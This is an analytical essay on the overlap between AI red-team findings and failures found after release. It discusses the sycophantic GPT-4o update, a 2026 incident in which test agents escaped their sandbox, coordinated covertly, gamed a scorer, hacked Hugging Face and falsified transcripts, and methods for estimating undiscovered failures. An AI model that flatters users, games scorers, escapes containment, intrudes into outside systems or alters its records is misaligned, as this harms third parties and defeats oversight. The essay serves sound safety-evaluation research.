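On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o, which turned out to be clearly more sycophantic than the one it replaced. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model seeking people's approval, especially through flattery or agreement, instead of improving its answers. According to OpenAI, the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

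OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a brief failure could reach many people.

OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, a much more detailed account published on 2 May, said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal (a score that the model learns to increase during training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding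 sycophancy in check.

The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good before release, but none of the tests used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

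OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results with those for the old one. The users seemed to like the update.

The expert testers, who spent time talking to the model, had more doubts. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the update's good numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

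The A/B test was probably a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for people.

The failure's status before release is debatable, but "outside the scope of testing" fits better than "known and accepted". OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it. Expert testers did feel that the model was slightly off, which could count as finding the failure. But it's hard to accept a harm that nobody has identified, and OpenAI itself said it "didn't catch this before launch". More jailbreak testing would not have helped, though asking the testers exactly what felt wrong might have.

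OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI still expected its tests to miss subtle problems that would appear only in real use.

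### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person telling them to. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The models worked through the tasks as agents with tools, and each agent should have been cut off from the internet and from the others. Hundreds of them took part in the attack.

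OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

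The trouble usually began with a task that was impossible by mistake. In some ExploitGym tasks, the vulnerability that the agent had to exploit could not be exploited. Agents given these tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and one of them set up the message board.

In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents took less than four hours to find a cheat that worked for every task. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how each agent had reached its answer, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. The most common reason they gave for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for credentials to share.

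As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that worried the agents, so the agents could have submitted the answers they had on the first day.

These motives come from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that drove their behaviour. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though these analysis agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators say they note any removal that was important to their conclusions.

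The GPT-4o failure arose in ordinary use, but this incident occurred while OpenAI had its product safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. OpenAI maintains that its product safeguards would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. It would therefore be wrong to infer that ChatGPT users were about to set off similar attacks, but the incident does show that agents can cause serious harm during a task when nobody has asked for that harm.

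### Whether earlier tests had shown the behaviour

OpenAI's own chronology contains several earlier signs:

- In early May an agent in a training run needed files from the internet, which it was not allowed to reach, and tried to break out to get them.
- By mid-May agents were leaving notes for each other in a shared service that supplied them with software packages. One used a stranger's Hugging Face credential, which was exposed online, to look for a missing file.
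- By 26 May agents had got onto the internet through that service. Around then an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

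The attack began to develop the next day. The agents found a new way to leave messages and got out through another flaw in the same service, one that nobody had known about.

In earlier runs, agents had already communicated with each other, escaped onto the internet and used other people's credentials, but hundreds of them had not worked together to break into another company. Whether OpenAI had found this failure before July depends on the match rule, as it did with the browser flaws that came back after an incomplete fix. The July escape was new if two findings match only when they involve the same flaw, but if any escape through the shared service counts, OpenAI had already seen the failure at least twice.

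One team at OpenAI had observed the message board in May. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it, or did not see why it mattered, when they dealt with the problem in early July. A log entry or an observation by one team does little good if the people who can stop the tests never learn of it, so a fair count of the failures a developer "found" should probably include only those that these people knew about.

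OpenAI may also have accidentally trained some of this behaviour into its models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe their environment when their proper tools weren't working, and some received rewards for it. One agent exploited a vulnerability to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got credit for solving the task.

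On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that it ignored obvious signs of escape in the preceding weeks. The state also alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

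OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also described steps OpenAI has taken since, such as publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

That reply doesn't really answer the charge that OpenAI should have seen the problem coming, which is easier to argue if every major lab has identified it. OpenAI offers a better defence in its technical report, where it says that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". An alert looks more important once people know what followed it. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret without knowing what counted as losing control, since an agent that briefly opens a forbidden web page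 is a much weaker warning than one that takes over a server.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to excuse on the grounds that its risks were clear only in hindsight. By then responders knew that the shared service had been compromised at administrator level, and they had linked earlier suspicious activity to ExploitGym. They could have foreseen another escape, though an attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents was much harder to foresee.

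### How use differs from a test

Conversations with real users can be much longer than a typical test. If a model has a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful reply at each turn, a one-turn test will almost never produce one, but a 200-turn conversation has an 18% chance of including at least one. The real risk may rise faster than this, because the model's input at each turn includes its earlier replies, including any that agreed with a user's false belief.

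ChatGPT can also remember things about a user between conversations. OpenAI found that in some cases this memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. A tester using a new account would not see this effect.

Some users are also much easier to harm than the people who test models. Value the Markets' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware cited a young Californian's suicide after "prolonged interactions" with a chatbot in a letter to OpenAI. They wrote that whatever safeguards existed had not worked. One death can't show how much the length of the conversations mattered, but a test that scores single replies to healthy adults would not cover long conversations or vulnerable users.

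An A/B test can hide harm to a small group even when that group takes part. If ten of a test's 10,000 users are in crisis, a new version could make all ten worse and still show a clear average improvement by raising satisfaction among the others from 55% to 60%. To detect the harm, the developer would have to look at those ten separately, and it may not know who they are.

Testing does not miss every failure that harms vulnerable users. In a lawsuit reported by Fortune (2026), Florida alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings about ChatGPT's dangers from experts inside and outside the company. If that is true, OpenAI knew about at least some of these failures and accepted them, and better testing would have done little to prevent them.

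Tools make failures more serious because a model that can only write text needs a person to act on what it writes. The ExploitGym agents could install software and run programs, and they used the service that supplied the software both to communicate with each other and to escape. A test of the same model without that service would have missed both problems. The tools in an actual product also vary by customer, so the developer can't test every combination.

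Running many agents also makes a difference, because one agent's discovery can change what all the others do. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. A tester who watches one agent will almost certainly not see this happen, but among 20,000 agents there is an 86% chance that at least one will start a board, which the others then only have to find.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and over 50 had joined the main board within a few hours of its first message. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A simple calculation based on the number of agents would badly underestimate the risk here, because it treats each failure as independent.

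### When a model recognises a test

All of these differences could in principle be reduced by making tests more realistic. It is harder to correct for a model that behaves differently because it has recognised that it is in a test. If it recognises a share s of the tests, the failure rate that testers measure is:

measured rate = s × (failure rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − s) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

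Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests and never fails in those, but fails 1% of the time otherwise. Testers will measure a failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the rate users will see. Running more tests of the same kind will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

The ExploitGym agents show that recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. They knew which test they were in, had read the paper that describes it, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold related material. Much of what they did was an attempt to fool a scorer, which most users' tasks don't have, so the test may have overstated how often the same models would attack outsiders in normal use. Programming is closer to the test, because an agent's code often has to pass automatic checks.

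Recognition can also affect the evidence that testers rely on. The agents studied how to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some false output. These trials were small and easy to spot, and Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But testers usually judge an agent by its transcript, so if models become good at altering transcripts, a clean one will be much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

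### Tests that gave a correct warning

Pre-release testing has sometimes pointed to a problem that appeared later. In a progress report covering June to August 2025, METR (2025) described using simple monitoring of models' written reasoning to catalogue cheating in its evaluations. The reasoning showed that the models knew users would not want them to cheat, but they cheated anyway. About a year later, the ExploitGym agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

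METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had documented dozens more incidents involving agents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anyone who followed this work had good reason to expect agents to cheat and leave their test environments, but they could not have predicted from it when this would happen or which company would be harmed.

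In most of these examples, one test predicted the result of another. The GPT-4o update is a better example of testing that predicted what happened in use, because some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong before release and millions of users then encountered it. The UK's AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to help with hacking before its release, and Amazon's researchers got similar help within days of the release. In both cases, people who worked directly with the model gave a useful warning, and the developer released the model anyway.

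There are probably many more correct warnings than the public record suggests, since users never meet the failures that a developer fixes before release.

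## Ways to measure the overlap for an AI system

Measuring overlap requires a rule for what counts as a match, and the choice of rule can change the result from 0% to 100%. Suppose a red team found three jailbreaks before a model's release and outsiders found four afterwards, all with different prompts. The overlap is 0% if a match requires the same prompt and 100% if any two jailbreaks count as a match.

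| Jailbreak | Found by | Technique | Safeguard that failed | Harm unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red team | A | Model's own refusals | Malware |
| 2 | Red team | A | Request classifier | Password theft |
| 3 | Red team | B | Model's own refusals | Fraud |
| 4 | Outsiders | A | Model's own refusals | Malware |
| 5 | Outsiders | C | Model's own refusals | Fraud |
| 6 | Outsiders | D | Request classifier | Malware |
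| 7 | Outsiders | E | Answer classifier | Password theft |

The red team's recall is 0% if two findings must share the exact prompt to match. It is 25% if they need only share a technique, because jailbreak 4 then matches. It is 75% if they need only defeat the same safeguard, and 100% if they need only unlock the same harm.

Requiring the red team and the adversary to have used the same prompt is too strict, since anyone can change a word. Matching by harm is too loose, because a red team that found one way to get the model to write malware would get credit for every way found later. Matching by technique is probably closest to what most people mean by "the same jailbreak", but techniques have no natural boundaries, and a broad enough description would cover a large share of all jailbreaks.

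*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests three ways to decide whether a failure is new. A developer can classify the failure using a fixed list of categories, measure how similar it is to earlier failures, or ask whether the fixes already in place would stop it. The third method resembles the one-patch test for software flaws, and a developer can carry it out by trying the outsiders' jailbreak on a copy of the system that has the fixes for everything the red team found.

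Under that rule, a crude fix that blocks a whole subject would match every jailbreak on that subject, so the developer would get credit for making the model less useful. The rule also doesn't work for accepted failures, which have no fix. It would be sensible to choose the rule before anyone sees the outsiders' findings, and to report recall under at least two rules.

### A dated ledger

The most direct way to measure recall is to compare what the red team had written down by release day with what outsiders found later:

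1. On release day the developer closes its list of internal findings and publishes a hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone edited the list.
2. Over a fixed period, such as six months, someone collects the failures outsiders find, from bounty reports, public posts and the developer's own logs.
3. Judges compare descriptions of the findings without knowing who found what or when, and decide which ones match.
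4. Recall is the number of outside findings with a match, divided by the number of outside findings.

If 12 of 40 outside findings have a match, recall is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. With 160 outside findings and the same recall, the interval would narrow to about 23% to 38%.

These intervals assume the findings are independent, which is unlikely if ten of them are variations on one jailbreak. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a standard correction for this problem in benchmarks. The correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of related items and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the 40 findings carry about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 15% to 51%.

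The judges' mistakes can distort the result more than the small sample does. Suppose the ledger has 500 entries and the judges wrongly declare a match in one comparison out of a thousand. Each of the 28 outside findings with no true match then has a 39% chance of getting a false one (1 − 0.999^500). On average, 11 of them would, raising the measured recall from 30% to about 58%. A developer could also raise its score by filling the ledger with vague entries. The judges should therefore also compare the outside findings with a decoy ledger of similar length from an unrelated system, to see how often they find matches that can't be real.

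The selection effect also affects recall calculated from the ledger. Suppose the red team found another 60 failures, which the developer fixed before release. If outsiders would have found none of the 60, recall is 30%. If they would have found all of them, it is (12 + 60) / (40 + 60), or 72%. So the ledger alone can only place recall between 30% and 72%, even before allowing for chance.

### Capture-recapture

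Capture-recapture uses two lists of failures to estimate how many both groups missed, which recall doesn't measure. Ecologists use it to count animals they can't see all at once. For example, they catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

For failures, let n1 be the number the red team found, n2 the number outsiders found, m the number both found, and N the unknown total. If the outsiders' finds are a fair sample of all failures, the red team should have found about the same share of them as of the whole population:

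m / n2 ≈ n1 / N, so N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

In the earlier example with 50 easy failures and 950 hard ones, the estimate is far too low. Each group finds 59 failures on average and they share 32.4, so the formula gives 59 × 59 / 32.4, or about 107, but the true number is 1,000. The two groups have found 86 different failures between them, so a developer who believed the estimate would think that 21 were left, when there are 914.

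In the example where each group has its own half, each finds 60 failures, including two that the other group also finds. The formula gives 60 × 60 / 2, or 1,800, which is nearly twice the true number.

The covariance explains both errors. With the expected overlap from the earlier probability model in place of m, the formula returns:

N × mean(a) × mean(b) / [mean(a) × mean(b) + cov(a, b)]

The estimate is too low if the same failures are easy for both groups to find, and too high if each group's easy failures are hard for the other. Chance also adds error when the overlap is small. If the groups would share two failures on average, there is a 14% chance that they share none, in which case the formula gives no usable estimate. The estimate is 3,600 if they share one failure and 900 if they share four.

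A third team would help reveal some of these problems, because each of the three possible pairs of teams would give its own estimate of the total. If those estimates differ widely, at least some of them must be wrong. But agreement wouldn't prove them right, because with three similar teams searching the population with 50 easy failures, every pair would give an estimate of about 107.

The estimate is more often too low than too high, because failures differ in difficulty and most testers have a lot in common. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a related estimate in a search over prompts, based on how many items the search has found exactly once and exactly twice. It treats the result as a minimum and applies it only to what the same search could eventually find. A red team should probably interpret its own estimate the same way. In the first example, reporting at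 least 107 failures would be correct but not very helpful.

### The chance that the next success is new

Good-Turing estimation needs only one team's results. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it during the Second World War while breaking Enigma codes. Suppose a red team records 500 successful attacks and sorts them into types, and 90 of the types occur only once. The chance that the next success will be of a new type is about:

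number of types seen once / number of successes = 90 / 500 = 18%

This works because a success whose type occurred only once would have been new to a team that had seen the other 499. That is true of 90 of the 500 successes, so about 18% of successes would be of a type new to a team with nearly this much experience.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the method to software testing by treating a program's behaviours as species and each test as a caught animal. A fuzzer might run ten million inputs and find 50 paths through the program that only one input took. The chance that the next input takes a new path is then about five in a million. If no input has triggered an error so far, any error the next input triggers must lie on a new path or in some other new behaviour, so this figure also limits the chance of finding one. In a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing on six open-source programs, Böhme's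 estimators had fairly small errors that shrank as testing went on.

The guarantee covers only what that fuzzer could produce. If it never generates a file larger than a megabyte, the estimate doesn't cover flaws that need larger files. A red team has the same problem. An automated attacker could repeat three kinds of jailbreak until it had 500 successes and had seen each kind succeed more than once. Its estimate would be 0%, although an outsider with a different tool might find a new kind on the first day.

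Repetition within a team's work also distorts the figure. If 300 of the 500 successes came from a tester reusing one jailbreak, the other 200 would contain all 90 of the types seen once, and the estimate without the repeats would be 45%. The better figure depends on whether the next attacker will also reuse jailbreaks that work.

Li and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that a developer who checks the estimate every day and stops when it looks low enough will tend to stop when it is low by chance. Their method gives an upper limit that, with 95% confidence, holds on every day at once, so the developer can check as often as it likes. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had identified failures and software had grouped these into 538 types. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new type of failure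 in the next session was below 10%.

The guarantee is weak for so much testing, partly because of the match rule. At most 1,033 sessions failed, and the failures were divided into 538 types, so each type occurred in fewer than two sessions on average and almost any failure would look new. With 20 broad types, the same sessions would have supported a much lower limit. Li and colleagues also note that their limit ignores how much harm a failure does. A team could certify a 1% chance of a new failure even if the only failure that mattered was within that 1%.

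*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing estimation from situations a system has never encountered to those it has encountered too rarely to handle reliably. This extension may suit AI models better, because a tester who has seen a type of failure once may still not know how often it happens.

### Planted failures

The methods above don't show the true number of failures. A developer can address this by planting a known number of them. If it plants 20 and the red team finds 15, the team's recall for planted failures is 75%.

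In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and had four teams investigate it without telling them the goal. Three teams found it. The fourth had only the API access a customer has, while the others could examine the model itself and its training data. The result suggests that access matters, but with only one planted goal, it doesn't show what share of a model's different failures a team would find.

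In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) produced 56 models with 14 planted behaviours between them, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A separate model counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

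With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Different tools were good at finding different behaviours. The agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts by chatting, but in only 37 when it also had a set of ready-made test conversations. For a habit of deferring to users, the same test conversations raised its successes from 17 to 41. A red team that used only one of these approaches could be very good at finding one failure and bad at finding the other.

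The result also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour. When models learned it from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts. When they learned it from example conversations, the tool helped much less, and nearly all of its advantage disappeared when the models were trained more strongly not to confess. Nobody knows which of these cases a naturally occurring failure would resemble. Recall could therefore be 80% for planted failures and much lower for real ones.

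Planting failures is still a good way to check whether a search can find anything at all. Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, argues that every red team should measure its success on a reference model known to have the failure it is looking for. She writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results.

The red team should also search some models with nothing planted in them. Suppose it reports a hidden behaviour in 90% of the planted models and 10% of the clean ones. If it then reports nothing for a new model, the odds that the model has such a behaviour fall by a factor of nine. If it had reported one in 85% of the clean models, the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.5. In AuditBench, the agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed, so its success rate would overstate how useful its reports are to someone who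 has to act on them.

### Two teams and one frozen version

A developer could also copy the model with all its safeguards and let two teams attack the copy separately. Nobody changes the copy during the trial, and neither team sees the other's reports. Judges then match the findings as they would for a ledger.

If the internal team finds 45 failures and the outsiders find 30, with 15 in common, the internal team found half of the outsiders' failures, a recall of 50%. The outsiders found a third of the internal team's. Since both teams attacked the same system, the difference between their lists can't be due to a fix or a new version.

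The closest published example is Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of bounty participants with expert red teamers, though it was accidental and includes few details about the experts.

A frozen copy can also be used to estimate how many of the fixed failures outsiders would have found. In the ledger example, recall was between 30% and 72% because nobody knew that number for the 60 fixed failures. If outsiders attack a copy from before the fixes and find 30 of the 60, recall becomes (12 + 30) / (40 + 30), or 60%. The real figure could be higher, because outsiders have months after a release and the trial would be shorter.

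The trial has to stay private because the copy contains failures that the developer already knows are dangerous. Malicious users and most of the public therefore can't take part, so the outsiders will be professionals who may think much like the internal team. One pair of teams is also a very small sample. Kaur argues that a campaign in which each attempt builds on the last should count as one trial, however many prompts it involves. By that standard, two teams that each send 10,000 prompts provide only one comparison. A developer would need several teams on each side to learn how much the result depends on who took part.

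### Forecasting rare behaviour

Most of the failures that outsiders find in an AI system come to light after its release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict how likely some of these failures were from tests in which the behaviour might never appear.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" measured the probability, however small, that each test prompt would get a harmful answer, and tracked how the highest probability grew as the number of prompts increased. If p is the highest probability among n prompts, −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with log n, so −log p shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

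Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. If p is that chance, the tenfold increase in prompts has multiplied −log p (using natural logarithms) by 5/6, from 13.8 to 11.5. If each of the next two tenfold increases does the same, −log p will fall to 8.0, so the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts should have a chance of about one in 3,000. Testers can make this forecast without having seen any harmful answers.

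Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest values in each test set. They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were. The method underestimated the chance 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method, and underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating.

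Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because the model can compute that directly. A smaller test looked for useful instructions anywhere in the answer. In that test, the predictions of whether the highest chance would exceed 50% were correct three times out of four.

The forecasts assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for each substance with one AI model and one set of instructions. Real attackers change their approach when something fails. The method would therefore forecast what happens if a red team continues its own attacks on a much larger scale, not what a new kind of attacker would find.

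Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the computation needed for the first step. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, and with 74% at least once in 10,000 tries per request. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

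Ten thousand tries per request is too many for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They then corrected for the change:

estimated chance = average of [harmful or not (1 or 0) × probability under the real model / probability under the altered model]

If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the real one to produce some harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a hundredth. This weighting gave about the same estimates as repeatedly sampling the real model, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate a chance of around one in 10,000.

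The method needs access to the model's internals, so a developer can use it on its own model but most outsiders can't. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking wording changes could change a prompt's chance of success by several orders of magnitude. The red team's prompt might have a one-in-a-million chance of success, while an outsider's version of the same request has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Under a loose match rule, the red team would count as having found that failure, but its estimate of the danger would be far too low.

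### Tests built from real conversations

For finding failures in ordinary use, people's conversations with a developer's previous model are better material than invented prompts. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with about 9,000 real user messages and found the test prompts over three times as similar to each other as to the messages. This gap makes the sets a poor guide to what most users will see, though it is unsurprising because they are meant to imitate attackers.

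In December 2025, OpenAI described tests built from production traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report a much larger trial covering about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then looked for new kinds of misbehaviour and counted the known kinds. After release, they repeated the counts on real traffic to see how accurate the predictions were.

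The researchers finalised their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 after the model was public but before they looked at the real results. They made the predictions for earlier releases retrospectively.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation got the direction right in 12. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven right. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation got 20 right and the existing tests got 16.

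The simulation was less good at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but it made some large errors. The largest was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think they can reduce.

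Calculator hacking also gives a very small measurement of recall. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT over these releases. When they later simulated that release, their automated audit found it. Recall was therefore one out of one, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 100%. They also already knew about the misbehaviour when they ran the simulation.

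Using real conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. A detector classed 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of real traffic as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of OpenAI's traditional tests.

The method is well suited to failures like the sycophantic GPT-4o update, provided the audit flags flattery as a problem. It is much less suited to attacks, because people who want to break a new model will write prompts that nobody sent to the old one, and because the main trial left out business customers and programmers using the API. The sample would probably also miss very rare failures.

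Outsiders can run a rougher version. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using about 100,000 of them, they predicted the rates of most kinds of misbehaviour in five OpenAI models to within a factor of about ten. The average error for the three newest models was about threefold. Errors for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. Few people were giving chatbots such tasks when WildChat's users donated their conversations, so outsiders currently have the least data about the fastest-growing uses.

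### The missing study

No published study appears to have measured the recall of an internal red team for a deployed AI model. The methods exist, but the data are private, and labs don't consistently report even simpler figures. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI companies, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. She also knew of no large public collection of real attacks on AI models. Outsiders would need one to build tests that resemble what attackers do.

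To make a measurement possible, a lab would need to publish the following for each kind of harm:

- how many failures its own staff had recorded by release day, and how many of these it had fixed or accepted, with the finds of invited outsiders counted separately;
- how many failures outsiders found within a stated period, including any the lab discovered in its logs, and which version each one affected;
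- the match rule, who applied it, and how many false matches they made with a decoy ledger;
- how many of the outside findings matched an internal one, by technique and by whether an existing fix would have stopped them;
- how many hours each side spent, and what access it had;
- how many of the fixed failures outsiders found when they attacked a copy from before the fixes.

All of these are counts or descriptions of procedure, so a lab could publish them without explaining how any jailbreak works. Readers couldn't check the counts themselves, so an independent auditor would need to see the ledger and the outside reports, confirm that the ledger still matched the hash from release day, and repeat the matching on a sample of the findings.

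## What low overlap implies and what it does not

Weak and strong red teams can both produce a low recall figure. If an auditor found that a lab's staff had recorded only 10% of the failures outsiders later reported, the lab would need to know why before it decided what to change.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The pool of failures is very large | Two groups with the same skills, tools and goals also share few findings | Block whole classes of failure and limit the damage each one can do |
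| The groups have different skills or tools | Two internal searches share many findings with each other but few with the outsiders' | Recruit testers who work as the outsiders do |
| The groups have different goals | Overlap is much higher for harms that both groups were looking for | Decide whether the outsiders' goals belong in the scope of testing |
| The match rule is narrow | Overlap jumps under a slightly looser rule, or existing fixes stop most of the outsiders' jailbreaks | Report recall under both rules and repair causes, not single prompts |
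| The developer fixed what attackers would have found | Outsiders who attack a copy from before the fixes find many of the fixed failures | Keep going, and stop judging the team by what outsiders find after release |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A very large pool of failures is easy to confuse with a difference in skills, because in both cases the two groups report mostly different failures. A second internal search by different people would help to tell them apart. If the two internal searches share 60% of their findings with each other but only 10% with the outsiders, the groups probably have different skills. If the internal searches also share only 10% with each other, the pool is probably so large that almost anyone who looks will find something new.

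Misreading low overlap can be expensive. If a model has 10,000 failures and each new tester finds 50, a lab that keeps hiring testers will keep getting new findings, but each hire will uncover at most 0.5% of the failures.

### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

Software security researchers argued about large pools of flaws two decades ago. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla considered a researcher who is the first to find a flaw in widely used software and can either report it or keep quiet.

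When a researcher reports a flaw, attackers learn about it from the fix and can attack the many users who are slow to install the update. Rescorla called the damage from these attacks C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet and an attacker finds the flaw later, the total damage is C_pub plus C_priv, the damage from attacks while only a few attackers know about the flaw.

| | Nobody else finds the flaw | An attacker finds it later |
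|---|---|---|
| Report it | C_pub | C_pub |
| Keep quiet | 0 | C_pub + C_priv |

If p is the chance of rediscovery, reporting reduces the expected cost of attacks only when:

p × (C_pub + C_priv) > C_pub

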